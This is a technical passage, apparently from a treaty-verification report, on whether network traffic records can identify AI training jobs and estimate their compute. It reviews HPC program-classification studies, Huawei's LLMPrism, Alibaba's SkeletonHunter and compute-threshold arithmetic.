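### Matrices and "dwarfs"

Both papers show flow matrices as heatmaps, with processes in place of nodes. The matrix for fvCAM, an atmospheric simulator running on 64 processes, has a band along the diagonal because processes send data to their immediate neighbors, as in any halo exchange. The matrix for SuperLU, which solves large systems of linear equations and also ran on 64 processes, looks different. Such solvers usually arrange their processes in a rectangular grid and send data along its rows and columns, which produces regular blocks and stripes.

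The molecular dynamics program NAMD is harder to characterize. The papers show two NAMD matrices for different arrangements of molecules, and their patterns differ. NAMD divides the simulated space among its processes, so the positions of the atoms affect which processes need each other's data. A verifier with one recorded NAMD matrix could therefore fail to recognize another NAMD job. The number of processes, the program's settings and the MPI software can also change the pattern.

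The researchers hoped to find something more stable in the underlying type of calculation. Computer scientists call these types "dwarfs", after a list of seven that Phillip Colella drew up for scientific computing in 2004. A dwarf is a pattern of computation and communication that many programs share, whatever language or numerical method they use. Colella's seven are:

- dense linear algebra, which works on full tables of numbers
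- sparse linear algebra, where most of the entries are zero
- spectral methods, such as Fourier transforms
- n-body methods, which calculate forces among particles
- structured grids, such as the regular blocks of a climate model
- unstructured grids, whose cells vary in shape and connections
- Monte Carlo methods, which repeat random trials and need little communication

Later researchers added six more classes for computing outside science, such as graph traversal. A program can belong to several of the 13 classes. fvCAM is a structured-grid code, and NAMD is an n-body code.

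### Comparing communication graphs

Whalen, Engle and colleagues began with simple descriptions of the communication graph. A process's degree is the number of links that leave it, and the degree distribution counts how many processes have each degree. Betweenness centrality measures how often a process lies on the shortest routes between others:

C(v) = Σ σ(s,t,v) / σ(s,t)

Here σ(s,t) is the number of shortest routes from process s to process t, σ(s,t,v) is the number of those routes that pass through v, and the sum runs over all pairs that exclude v. A coordinating process has a high value. Neither measure worked well by itself. Two runs of the benchmark program MADbench had similar degree distributions but very different centrality distributions, so a classifier using centrality would have treated them as different programs. A classifier using degree would have matched them correctly,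 but many unrelated programs also have similar degree distributions. Both measures change with the number of processes.

Exact graph matching checks whether two graphs have the same links once their processes are renumbered. A graph of 64 processes can't match a whole graph of 256, so the researchers tested whether the smaller graph matched part of the larger one. The worst-case time for this test grows with the factorial of the number of processes. Even small differences prevent a match, so the test failed on programs like NAMD. It matched only 26.6 percent of pairs of runs from the same program, though it never matched runs from different programs.

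A looser comparison uses motifs, which are small groups of linked processes that appear more often than chance would predict. The software counts each possible group of three or four processes in the real graph and in randomized versions of it. It then calculates

z = (N₀ − Nᵣ) / s

where N₀ is the real count, Nᵣ the average count in the random graphs, and s the standard deviation of the random counts. Two graphs can have similar proportions of motifs without matching link by link, so this method tolerates some variation. Groups of four worked much better than groups of three. Groups of five might have done better still, but counting them took too much computing, and even groups of four took days. The researchers had to leave out some of the larger graphs, especially those with 512 or more processes.

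Their best method compared the mix of MPI calls each process made and ignored the shape of the graph. Suppose process 1 makes 15 send calls, 20 receive calls and 5 synchronization calls in one run, and 18, 19 and 4 in another. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test adds up each run's shares in order and finds the largest gap between the running totals. These are 37.5, 87.5 and 100 percent in the first run and 43.9, 90.2 and 100 percent in the second, so the largest gap is 6.4 points. With about 40 calls per run, a gap of that size could easily be chance, so the test treats the processes as alike. With the same shares but 2,000 calls per run, it would treat them as different. The researchers repeated the test for each pair of processes with the same number in the two runs, and classified the runs as the same program if enough pairs matched. Half the number of processes in the smaller run worked well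 as the threshold.

| Method | Same program, matched | Different programs, matched | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching of part of a graph | 26.6% | 0.0% | 18 minutes |
| Motifs of three processes | 51–57% | 4–8% | hours |
| Motifs of four processes | 78–79% | 2% | days |
| Distribution of calls | 92.3% | 0.5% | under 2 minutes |

These rates apply to comparisons between two runs. At a false-match rate of 0.5 percent, an operator who compared one new log with 300 logs from other programs would get 1.5 false matches on average, and would need another rule to choose among the matches. The method also failed on programs the researchers call "swiss-army", such as Matlab, which can run many kinds of calculation. The usual software for building AI models is similarly flexible, since one package can run both training and inference.

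### Learning from individual log entries

In the 29-program study, Whalen, Peisert and Bishop trained classifiers to name the program behind each log entry. The simplest was naive Bayes, which estimates how often each program produces each value of each feature and multiplies the results:

P(program | entry) ∝ P(program) × P(type | program) × P(size | program) × …

The multiplication assumes that the features are independent within a program, which is often false. In Cactus, for instance, the messages that repeated most often were also very small. A tree-augmented version of naive Bayes adds the most informative links between features. It measures the strength of a link between features X and Y, given the program Z, by their conditional mutual information:

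I(X;Y|Z) = Σ P(x,y,z) log₂ [P(x,y|z) / (P(x|z) P(y|z))]

This is zero when knowing X doesn't help predict Y once the program is known. The algorithm connects all the features in the tree whose links have the largest total. The researchers also tested random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data.

They scored each classifier with F1, which combines recall, here counted per program, with precision (the share of the entries labeled as a program that really belong to it):

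F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Naive Bayes averaged 80.7 percent accuracy, tree-augmented naive Bayes 88.1 percent and the random forest 88.3 percent. Random guessing among 29 equally common programs would be right about 3 percent of the time. The random forest made fewer systematic errors than tree-augmented naive Bayes, but its predictions varied about four times as much from one training sample to another.

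The classifier mostly confused programs that share a dwarf or a software library. PARATEC, a materials science program, was the hardest to identify, with a recall of 63.1 percent. About 11 percent of its missed entries were labeled as VASP, also a materials science program built on spectral methods, and another 11 percent as linear algebra in two other programs. The researchers expected a classifier that named only the dwarf to do substantially better, but they did not test this. The pattern of errors is discouraging for a treaty, because a verifier would have to distinguish training from inference, and on the same model both consist mainly of dense linear algebra, which is a single dwarf.

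The 88 percent applies to individual log entries, not whole jobs. A job produces many entries, and a vote among them could be more reliable than any single one. But the researchers appear to have divided entries, rather than whole runs, between training and testing, so they could have tested a classifier on entries from a run it had also trained on. They also balanced the programs by resampling, which can put copies of the same entry in both sets. Accuracy on a new run could therefore be lower. The results for NAMD are not reliable evidence of how well the classifiers handle a changing pattern, because its three printed scores are identical to those for Cactus, which may be a copying error.

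### From program logs to network monitoring

The call-distribution method would be hard for a treaty monitor to use, because it depends on the names of MPI calls and compares processes by number, an order that the prover's software assigns. The version of the motif test that treated all calls alike is closer to what a verifier could do with a flow matrix. With groups of four processes, it matched 77.6 percent of pairs from the same program and 2.2 percent of pairs from different programs. A verifier would also have byte counts, which that test did not use. But IPM logs a broadcast as a single call with no specific recipient, while a switch carries the separate transfers that deliver it. The verifier's graph would therefore differ from IPM's, and it would also lack the messages that stay inside a node.

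Logging inside the program also needs the user's cooperation. Chunduri, Parker and colleagues (2018), in *Characterization of MPI Usage on a Production Supercomputer*, used a similar tool, Autoperf, on Argonne National Laboratory's Mira supercomputer. Autoperf was in regular use there, but its logs covered only 23 percent of the computing time in 2016 and 2017. Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2020), who also studied Mira, cite anecdotal evidence that heavy users, who had no violation to hide, switched the tool off because they feared it would slow their programs. Peisert expected that disguising a program's communication would slow it down, perhaps substantially, but did not test this.

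None of the programs in the Berkeley logs trained or served an AI model, so the studies give no error rate for telling AI from simulation. The Mira logs suggest where errors could arise. Chunduri and colleagues found that the most heavily used MPI operation was an all-reduce of 256 bytes or less, but nearly 20 percent of jobs also used all-reduces of at least 512 kilobytes. These are still far smaller than a large model's gradient sum, which runs to gigabytes, but fine-tuning methods that update few weights could produce all-reduces of similar size. About 20 percent of jobs spent almost no time communicating, which the researchers attribute to Monte Carlo programs. In network telemetry, such a job could look much like an inference service that runs inside single nodes.

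### Later work with hardware counters

Later researchers avoided modifying programs by reading counters that the machines already keep. In *Taxonomist*, Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018) collected 721 measurements of memory, processors and network cards per second from each node of Volta, a 52-node Cray supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories. They reduced each measurement to 11 statistics, such as its average and maximum, and trained a separate classifier for each of 11 scientific benchmark programs. If no classifier was at least 75 percent confident, the system labeled the job "unknown", an option that Peisert's classifiers lacked.

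When the training data included every program and every input, the random forest's F-score rounded to 100 percent. It stayed above 95 percent when the researchers withheld one input setting per program, which is some evidence that rich data can overcome the NAMD problem. The system also labeled nearly all of 58,366 ordinary user jobs as unknown, along with password crackers and cryptocurrency miners. "Unknown" counted as correct for all of these jobs, so a system that labeled everything unknown would also have passed that part of the test. A treaty monitor built this way could learn a list of permitted programs and flag everything else, but it would also flag every new scientific code.

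A network-card counter was the most useful measurement for recognizing three of the 11 programs, including one that calculates Fourier transforms. For the other eight, the most useful one was a memory or processor measurement, which a verifier outside the node could not read.

Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues (2021), in *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition*, tested single measurements on a published part of the same data. For each node, they averaged one counter over the second minute of a run, rounded the result, and looked it up in a dictionary of earlier runs. Three network-card counters, each used alone, gave F-scores of 95 or 96 percent. This is the best evidence in this line of work that traffic volume alone can identify a program, without any record of who communicated with whom. But they tested these counters only on programs and inputs already in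 the dictionary. In their tests with a memory counter, recognition was weaker for new input sizes, and they doubted whether the fingerprints would remain distinct for a larger set of programs.

Classifiers can also score highly on production data. Liu and colleagues classified 127,585 tasks from Mira under 21 labels with 99.5 percent accuracy, using seven features. Only one feature, the share of running time spent in MPI, directly measured communication between processes. They divided the tasks at random, so near-identical repeats of a job probably fell into both the training and the test data. Their labels were program file names, which may be unreliable. In *ARcode*, Li, Cook and Chen (2023) checked the program names derived from job scripts on Cori, a supercomputer at Berkeley Lab's computing center, and found that about 42 percent were wrong. Their own classifier used power draw, processor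 activity and memory. Network measurements were available on Cori, but they chose measurements they expected other supercomputers to have too.

Some recent work identifies programs from their files instead of from runtime measurements. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, argue that methods based on resource use are often unreliable because inputs and system noise change a program's behavior. They compare program files using fuzzy hashes, short codes that stay similar when two files are similar. Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025), in *SIREN*, applied this approach on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, for users who had opted in. The approach requires access to the prover's files, which network monitoring is meant to avoid.

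None of these studies tested a classifier on switch counters from a machine that runs both AI and simulation, although such machines are now common. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) describes scientific projects that combine training, inference and simulation at the same facility. A single program can also combine AI and simulation. *Minos* (2026), a study of power use, includes DeePMD, which uses a neural network to help simulate molecules. A treaty would have to specify whether such a job counts as AI before anyone could label it for a classifier.

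Switch counters can also fail to separate one job's traffic from another's, a more basic limitation that *SAKURAONE* (2026) documents on a Japanese cluster used to develop language models. The counters there record only the total traffic for a whole group of servers. Around the peak of one training job, traffic between the servers and their switches ranged from 255 to 627 gigabytes per second, but a separate six-node job was using the same switches. Other measurements on the cluster came only every 60 seconds, too seldom to show the bursts within a training step.

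## Huawei Cloud: finding jobs in flow records

A flow record lists both ends of a transfer, so it can be used to separate jobs whose traffic a switch counter adds together. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses these records to find training runs on a shared platform. The researchers work at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, which rents accelerators to many customers. Customers run their own software, and the company can't look inside it. To find the machine or link at fault when a training run slows down, the company has to know which machines the run is using.

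LLMPrism works without the tenants' help. The switches copy, or "mirror", passing traffic to a collector, which turns the copies into flow records. The system uses these records to work out which accelerators belong to each job, how the tenant divided the model among them, and when each training step begins and ends. The Berkeley researchers did not have to solve the first of these problems, because their logging tool produced a separate log for every run of a program.

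A treaty verifier would be in a similar position to Huawei Cloud, with two differences. First, mirroring copies the packets themselves, so a prover would probably insist on equipment that keeps the flow records and discards the content. Second, the records list network addresses, and only an inventory of the data center shows which addresses belong to the same node. Huawei Cloud has its own inventory, but a verifier would have to get one from the prover and check it against the cabling.

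### Merging accelerators into jobs

The program starts with each accelerator in its own group. It then reads the flow records for a period and merges the groups of any two accelerators that exchanged a flow. Two accelerators end up in the same group if a chain of flows connects them, even if they never exchanged data directly. A gradient ring therefore forms one group, although each member sends only to its neighbor. This method needs a single pass through the records, whereas the Berkeley researchers' motif counts took days.

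These groups are usually smaller than the jobs, because tensor parallelism keeps much of the traffic inside the nodes. *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026), a study of network congestion on shared training clusters, explains the pattern. When eight accelerators in a node each hold one slice of every layer, each accelerator sums its gradients with those of the accelerators holding the same slice in other nodes. The job then has several separate rings, and no two rings share a back-end link.

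One of their examples is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 128 accelerators, with tensor groups of eight, four pipeline stages and four data-parallel copies. If the pipeline also connects matching slices, as is usual, accelerators exchange data between the 16 nodes only with those in the same position in other nodes. Merging accelerators linked by flows then gives eight groups of 16, and a verifier who stopped there would underestimate the job's size by a factor of eight.

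LLMPrism therefore lists the nodes that each group occupies and merges all groups whose lists are identical. The eight groups in the Llama example occupy the same 16 nodes, so they become one job of 128 accelerators. This rule relies on the common cloud computing practice of giving each training job whole nodes.

### A small example and its failures

In this example, four nodes, A to D, have two accelerators each. One job runs on A and B, and another runs on C and D. Each job splits its layers between the two accelerators in a node and keeps a data-parallel copy of the model on each of its nodes. The back-end switches record four pairs of accelerators exchanging gradients. The top row of the table shows how LLMPrism's rules turn these four pairs into four groups and then into the correct two jobs. In the other rows, one or two stray flows pass between nodes B and C.

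| Pairs that exchange flows | Groups after merging by flow | Jobs after comparing nodes |
|---|---|---|
| A1–B1, A2–B2, C1–D1, C2–D2 | {A1, B1}, {A2, B2}, {C1, D1}, {C2, D2} | Two jobs of four |
| The same four, plus B1–C1 | {A1, B1, C1, D1}, {A2, B2}, {C2, D2} | Three jobs, of four, two and two |
| The same four, plus B1–C1 and B2–C2 | {A1, B1, C1, D1}, {A2, B2, C2, D2} | One job of eight |

A single stray flow between two jobs joins half of one to half of the other. The remaining halves no longer match anything because their node lists differ from the merged group's. The number of bytes makes no difference, so a brief test message could do as much damage as a large transfer.

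Comparing nodes can also fail when there are no stray flows. If one tenant rents A1 and B1 while another rents A2 and B2, the switches record the pairs A1–B1 and A2–B2, exactly as they would for a single job on both nodes. LLMPrism then merges the two tenants' jobs into one. The endpoints alone can't distinguish these cases, but the timing might, since two independent jobs would rarely have steps of the same length.

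LLMPrism assumes that only accelerators in the same training job communicate with each other. This is reasonable on a well-separated network. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes a Huawei machine with 384 AI processors that carries storage and control traffic on a separate network, so that traffic can't create false links between jobs on the compute network. But normal operation can still break the assumption. For example, a system by Zabreyko and colleagues moves parts of running jobs between nodes to reduce congestion. If one job leaves an accelerator and another takes it over during the same recording period, that accelerator appears in the flows of both, and LLMPrism would merge the two jobs.

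How often this happens depends on how long the record is. In a simulated cluster of 1,024 accelerators at 80 percent load, Zabreyko and colleagues found that their system had to rearrange jobs about once every 102 minutes. A one-minute record would overlap with such a move about 1 percent of the time, while a full-day record would contain about 14 of them. But a short record can make one job look like several. A minute covers several steps of Meta's large training run, but a run that synchronized only every few minutes could appear as several groups.

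A verifier could make the rule more robust by grouping two accelerators into the same job only if they exchange a minimum volume of data, or only if they do so in several successive records. The volume test would filter out stray control messages but not the transfer of a saved model to a new node, which can be as large as a gradient exchange. Requiring repeated exchanges would filter out that transfer too, but the answer would be slower. The delay matters little for a treaty, because the runs that matter to it last for days.

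The verifier also needs records from the switches that the nodes connect to directly. A job that fits inside one rack sends nothing to the higher switches. Zabreyko and colleagues note that when a gradient ring covers several racks, each rack has one flow leaving and one entering, however many of its accelerators take part. If a ring had 64 accelerators split evenly between two racks, a monitor on the higher switches would record at most four of them, and the job's estimated extent would be at least 16 times too small.

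### Steps and parallelism

After identifying the accelerators in a job, LLMPrism tries to label each communicating pair as pipeline parallel or data parallel. It first divides the pair's flows into training steps using change-point detection, a statistical method for finding where the pattern of a sequence shifts. For example, if flows start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds and then at 19, 20, 21 and 22 seconds, the 16-second gap likely marks a boundary between steps.

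The next rule classifies pairs by the sizes of their flows. The portions of a batch that pass through a pipeline are the same size, so all of a pipeline pair's flows in a step should be equally large. Data-parallel flows vary more, because layers differ in size and the software sends their gradients in several pieces. The rule labels a pair as pipeline if its flows in one step are all 64 megabytes, for example, and as data-parallel if they are 400, 400 and 250 megabytes. It uses only the sizes in the flow records, so the operator doesn't have to know which model the tenant is training.

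The labeling can go wrong when a data-parallel pair happens to send pieces of equal size, or when the collector misses some of the flows. LLMPrism corrects such errors by checking how the labeled pairs connect. Accelerators in a data-parallel group all hold the same part of the model, so if P shares gradients with Q, and Q with R, all three must belong to the same group. Suppose that P, Q, R and S form a ring, and LLMPrism labels three of its links as data parallel and the fourth, between S and P, as pipeline. The three correct links show that S and P are in the same group, so LLMPrism relabels the fourth as data parallel.

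The correction works only if the two nodes on a mislabeled link are also connected by another data-parallel route. In the four-node example, A1 and B1 form a data-parallel group by themselves, so no other route could reveal a wrong label on their link. If two links in a ring are mislabeled, the ring splits into two pieces, and connectivity alone can't show that they belong together. The opposite error could spread, because a pipeline link mislabeled as data-parallel would join two groups that hold different layers.

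The estimated extent of a job depends only on the merging, so none of this changes it. The verifier can use the labels to learn more about the job's structure, such as how many copies of the model are training at once. Engineers at Alibaba Cloud recover a similar structure from the timing of bursts instead of the sizes of flows.

LLMPrism uses the steps and labels to build a timeline for each accelerator, showing when it was communicating and, by elimination, when it was probably computing. Huawei Cloud wants to use the timelines to find slow machines. A verifier could use them to establish how long a job ran and whether it kept a steady rhythm.

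### The evaluation

LLMPrism found 19 training jobs among 2,880 accelerators using one minute of flow records. If those jobs occupied the whole cluster, they averaged about 150 accelerators each. Jiang and colleagues then tested the labels on five jobs with 1,024 accelerators each. The labels were right for about 96 percent of the pairs without the connectivity correction and for all of them with it. The reconstructed timelines differed from the real ones by less than 0.3 percent.

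The most useful finding for a verifier is that one minute of records was enough to separate jobs on a busy production platform. But nineteen jobs are too few to rule out a sizable error rate, and the conditions were favorable because all five large jobs were training runs by paying customers who had nothing to hide from the company. Perfect labels on 1,024 accelerators also don't imply equally good results for other model designs. In mixture-of-experts models, the sizes of the exchanges vary with the text, so the rule about equal sizes may not work for them. The merging should be easier for such models, though, because expert traffic between nodes connects nearly all of a job's accelerators directly.

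The larger gap for a treaty is that LLMPrism treats every job as a training run. Its evaluation gives something like a detection rate but no false-alarm rate, because it includes no permitted workloads that could be mistaken for training.

### Groups that are not training runs

Machines serving a model also form connected groups. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *ARK* that it is now common to process prompts on one set of machines and generate answers on another, and that the company behind the Kimi chatbot does this at production scale. Key-value caches pass between the two sets, connecting them.

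Lin and colleagues simulate a small service in which eight accelerators on one node process prompts and eight on another generate answers. After enough requests, cache transfers would link all 16, and LLMPrism's rules would group them into one job on two nodes. Cache size depends on prompt length, so the flows between a pair of accelerators would vary in size, and LLMPrism labels pairs with varied flow sizes as data-parallel. A verifier who took this label as proof that the accelerators were summing gradients would mistake the service for training.

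A grid simulation would probably get the pipeline label instead, because the flows of a halo exchange between two blocks are all the same size. LLMPrism has only two labels and, unlike *Taxonomist*, no "unknown" option, so it assigns one of the two to each pair of accelerators whatever the job is. The labels describe the structure of a job that other evidence has already identified as training, and they can't be used to identify training jobs.

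For inference, even the boundary of a job is unclear. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes a service in which 160 processors on 20 nodes generate answers together. Their expert traffic stays on a fast internal network that joins all 384 processors, while caches from the machines that read prompts arrive on a separate network. A monitor on the cache network would not record the expert traffic, but it could still group many of the processors by the machines that send them caches. If several independent copies of the model received caches from the same machines, they would merge into one large group. Copies that each fit inside one node and read their own prompts would produce no groups, even if they served the same number of users.

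Monte Carlo programs also disappear from the graph. They hardly communicate, so LLMPrism would treat each of their accelerators as unconnected. This matters less for a treaty that restricts only training, as long as the verifier does not assume that ungrouped machines are idle.

### From extent to computing

If other evidence shows that a group is a training run, its extent and duration can be used to estimate its size. In its guidelines for estimating training runs under the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives developers the same formula as the one above, which multiplies chips, speed, utilization and time. One of its examples is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilization, the training took 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

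For a cluster the size of Huawei Cloud's large jobs, take 1,024 H100s at 40 percent utilization for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds:

1,024 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 1.05 × 10^24 operations.

This is just over the limit set by the draft treaty's ban. Flow records can show how many accelerators a job used and how long it ran, and LLMPrism's small timing error suggests that duration would add little to the uncertainty. The inventory identifies the chip. Utilization is harder to obtain, because a pair of accelerators can exchange the same gradients whether they compute efficiently or waste half their time.

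*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research center, gives 20 to 60 percent as the usual range of utilization for language models. In the example, this puts the total between about 5 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^24 operations. The total also depends on the number format, because an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. At 60 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, the same cluster would perform slightly more than 3 × 10^24 operations in the same month, six times the lowest estimate. The Commission expects developers to estimate their own runs to within 30 percent, which they can do because they know their utilization and number format.

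Counting arithmetic from the model's design avoids this problem. For a dense model, the total is about six times the parameter count times the number of training tokens. Erben and colleagues report that this method and the hardware method usually agree to within a factor of two. But counting from the design requires the model's architecture and the size of its training data, which developers may regard as secret and which flow records don't contain. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation partly for this reason.

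The uncertainty matters only for jobs near a limit, which can be identified by counting accelerator-days. An H100 performs about 10^20 operations per day at 60 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, and about 1.7 × 10^19 at 20 percent in 16-bit arithmetic. A training run on H100s is therefore below 10^24 operations if it has used fewer than about 9,700 accelerator-days, and above it if it has used more than about 58,500. Between these two figures, the verifier needs to know more about the chips' utilization and arithmetic precision. A run on 1,024 H100s is in this uncertain range from about 9.5 to 57 days after it starts.

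The figures are proportional to the limit, so the bans at 10^25 and 10^27 operations that Koopmanschap and Barten list from other proposals would raise them by factors of 10 and 1,000. Two of those proposals also cap a cluster's speed, at 10^19 or 10^20 operations per second. To check a speed cap, the verifier needs only the extent and the chip's data sheet, and doesn't have to estimate duration or utilization. A group of 1,024 H100s has a peak of about 10^18 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, well below both caps.

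### Bounding small jobs

A verifier can use the same calculation to clear many jobs without classifying them. The table shows how soon a group of H100s could reach the draft treaty's thresholds for reporting and for prohibition, assuming 60 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Accelerators in the group | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 days | 3.3 years |
| 64 | 37 hours | 5 months |
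| 256 | 9 hours | 38 days |
| 1,024 | 2.3 hours | 9.5 days |

A group that stops before the time in the middle column needs no approval, whether it was training, serving or simulating. The Meta training jobs that Wang and colleagues studied used between about 32 and 700 accelerators. In 10 hours on H100s, the smallest would use about 13 accelerator-days, far below the reporting line of about 97, and the largest would use about 290. A verifier could therefore clear the smallest job by its extent but would need to look more closely at the largest. For a bound that holds at any utilization, the verifier would assume the full rated speed, which shortens all the times in the table by 40 percent.

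Jobs inside a single node leave no records on the back-end switches, but the top row shows that this is tolerable on clusters of eight-accelerator nodes. One node of H100s would need more than three years to reach the ban, whereas Erben and colleagues put the training time of current leading models at two to four months. This reasoning doesn't apply to the 72-accelerator racks described earlier. A single node could also reach the reporting line in 12 days, so flow records alone can't enforce that line.

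"Small" in this sense has little to do with the size of the model. The Commission's guidelines list eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, that took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. Under the draft treaty, training any of them would need approval, but none would break the ban. Developers now train small models on so much data that a verifier who estimated a model's size from its gradient traffic could badly underestimate the computing used to train it.

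The bound also depends on recognizing a job as the same one after it changes size or moves to other machines. When a run uses different numbers of accelerators at different times, the Commission's guidelines apply the formula to each period and add the results. Suppose a job uses 512 H100s for 10 days and 1,024 for the next 20, at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. Over those 25,600 accelerator-days, it performs about 8.8 × 10^23 operations. A verifier who treated the larger group as a new job would count only 7 × 10^23 operations for that job.

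Moving a job between nodes creates the same risk. In a small test, Zabreyko and colleagues needed about nine seconds, apart from other delays, to move part of a training job and resume it. If a monitor groups each minute's records separately, a job that moved entirely would look like one job ending and another beginning. A verifier would have to match the two by their size, step length and flow sizes, or find the transfer that carried the saved model from the old nodes to the new ones. If the model went through storage instead, that transfer would not appear in the compute network's records.

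### Several groups, one effort

Adding up the periods of one job doesn't show whether separate jobs contribute to the same model. Imagine a developer with 40 groups of 64 H100s, each running for 30 days. One group uses 1,920 accelerator-days and performs at most about 2 × 10^23 operations, well below the ban threshold. All 40 together could perform about 8 × 10^24. The groups may be running unrelated experiments, which would be 40 jobs that need approval, or their results may go into a single model, in which case the developer may have trained far past the limit. The communication graph is the same in both cases, with 40 groups and no links between them.

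Developers have ordinary reasons to divide work this way. One group may train a model for a month and save it to storage, and another may load it later and continue training. Some groups may run inference to write practice problems and answers that another group uses as training data, sometimes as part of reinforcement learning. One effort can also use several companies' data centers, as Erben and colleagues point out, in which case no single facility's records cover all of it.

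The Commission's guidelines count computing inherited from an earlier model's weights toward a model's total. They also count computing used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. Exploratory experiments that only inform the developer's staff do not count, nor do tests of a finished model. Two groups with identical traffic can therefore be counted differently, depending on what the developer later does with their output.

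Experts disagree about how to count the computing behind a model made by combining others. Suppose a developer trains ten models separately, with 2 × 10^23 operations each, and merges their weights. The Commission's guidelines include the computing behind all the weights, or 2 × 10^24 operations. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten by default, or 2 × 10^23, because they see no evidence yet that developers combine models to get around a threshold. They add that regulators might have to switch to the sum if that changed. Under the draft treaty's limits, the merged model would be a violation by the Commission's count, but would need approval by Erben and colleagues' count.

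A verifier can still estimate a range for the developer's biggest training effort. The largest single training group gives the minimum, and the total for all of the developer's accelerators gives the maximum. If the maximum is below 10^24, the verifier doesn't need to know how the groups relate. In the example with 40 groups, the minimum is below the ban's threshold and the maximum is above it, so the verifier would have to ask what the developer did with the saved models and generated data.

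## Alibaba Cloud: finding a job's structure from burst timing

Alibaba Cloud runs a system that measures how much data each network card carries every second and uses the timing of bursts to infer which cards exchange data. It needs less information than Huawei Cloud's method, which requires flow records that list both ends of every transfer. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. The name comes from the "traffic skeleton", the paper's term for the network paths that a training job regularly uses.

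To find broken connections, the system's software agents send small test messages between the cards in a job and measure delays and losses. Testing every pair among 2,048 cards took about 34 minutes, but a connection that fails for more than four seconds can crash a whole training run. Testing only the pairs that the system inferred were in use took 25 seconds. It has to infer them because Alibaba Cloud can't see how its customers divide their models.

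### Bursts in one-second readings

Customers train their models in containers, isolated packages that hold a program and the software it needs. Most containers at Alibaba have eight network cards, one for each accelerator, so a container usually corresponds to a whole node. Liu and colleagues plot the traffic of four cards in one container over about 15 minutes. The cards carry little or no traffic most of the time, with regular peaks of up to 15 gigabits per second. They attribute these peaks to the summing of gradients at the end of each training step.

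The cards can carry 200 or 400 gigabits per second, and the real peaks come close to that limit. The readings are much lower because the monitoring system records only one average per second. A card that sends at 400 gigabits per second for 37.5 milliseconds and nothing for the rest of the second gets a reading of 15 gigabits per second, the same as a card that sends at 150 gigabits per second for 100 milliseconds. The average preserves the volume, about 1.9 gigabytes in both cases, but not the burst's rate or duration. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a conference summary of the company's network design, gives 400 gigabits per second as an example rate for the periodic bursts on each host.

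The usual tool for finding a repeating pattern in such readings is the Fourier transform, which expresses a series as a sum of waves. For N readings x₀, x₁, … taken f times per second, it calculates

X(k) = Σ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N)

where the sum runs over all N readings. The magnitude of X(k) measures how strongly the traffic repeats at a frequency of k × f/N. Five minutes of one-second readings give 300 values. A 30-second step, typical of Alibaba's jobs, repeats ten times in that period and produces a peak at k = 10. The neighboring values of k correspond to steps of 33 and 27 seconds, so a verifier would need a longer record, of about 15 minutes, to separate a 30-second step from a 31-second one.

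Bursts don't have to be evenly spaced for this method to work. Tarraf, Bandet and colleagues (2023) used the same transform in *Capturing Periodic I/O Using Frequency Techniques* to find how often scientific programs write to storage. In tests on artificial records with irregular pauses between bursts, the median error in the estimated period stayed below 5.5 percent as long as the standard deviation of the pauses was at most half their average length. Occasional slow steps, like those that *Holmes* reports, should therefore not hide a training run's period.

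Sampling too slowly is a bigger problem. A monitor needs at least two readings per cycle, so one-second readings can't reliably measure steps shorter than two seconds. Shorter steps can appear to repeat at a false frequency, which is called aliasing. *Crux* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Alibaba system that estimates step lengths with a Fourier transform. It reports a small language model whose step took 1.53 seconds. In one-second readings, that step would seem to repeat every 2.9 seconds. When another job competed for the same links, the real step lengthened to 1.70 seconds, but the apparent one would shrink to 2.4. *CASSINI* (2023), a study of job scheduling, includes an image-recognition model with an even shorter step of 255 milliseconds. Each one-second reading would average about four of these steps, so the readings would be almost flat.

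A run that breaks the draft treaty's ban could have steps this short. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations. If 1,000 accelerators each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run lasts about a month, and each step takes 0.6 seconds with a batch of 4 million tokens. The verifier would want about ten readings per second from each card. At eight bytes per reading, 40,000 cards would produce about 280 gigabytes a day, which is easy to store.

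Much finer measurements exist, but they depend on the prover's software. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes a tool that tracks traffic at microsecond scale from inside training programs' communication library. The developers average over a sliding window because readings for single messages are unstable, but they warn that too long a window hides short changes.

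### From rhythms to groups

SkeletonHunter applies a short-time Fourier transform to each card's readings. The transform analyzes successive short windows separately, so it also captures changes in the rhythm over time. Liu and colleagues tried two other methods and chose this one because it needed the least computing.

The next step relies on the symmetry of data parallelism, in which cards in the same position in different copies of the model should have nearly identical traffic. SkeletonHunter groups cards with similar frequency patterns by hierarchical clustering, which typically starts with every card on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. If there are N cards in k groups, with sizes n₁ to nₖ and an average size m, the system looks for groups that minimize

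σ² = (1/k) Σ (nᵢ − m)²

which favors groups of equal size. The average size, rounded to a whole number, must divide N exactly. No group may contain two cards from the same host, because the accelerators in one host normally hold different parts of the same copy.

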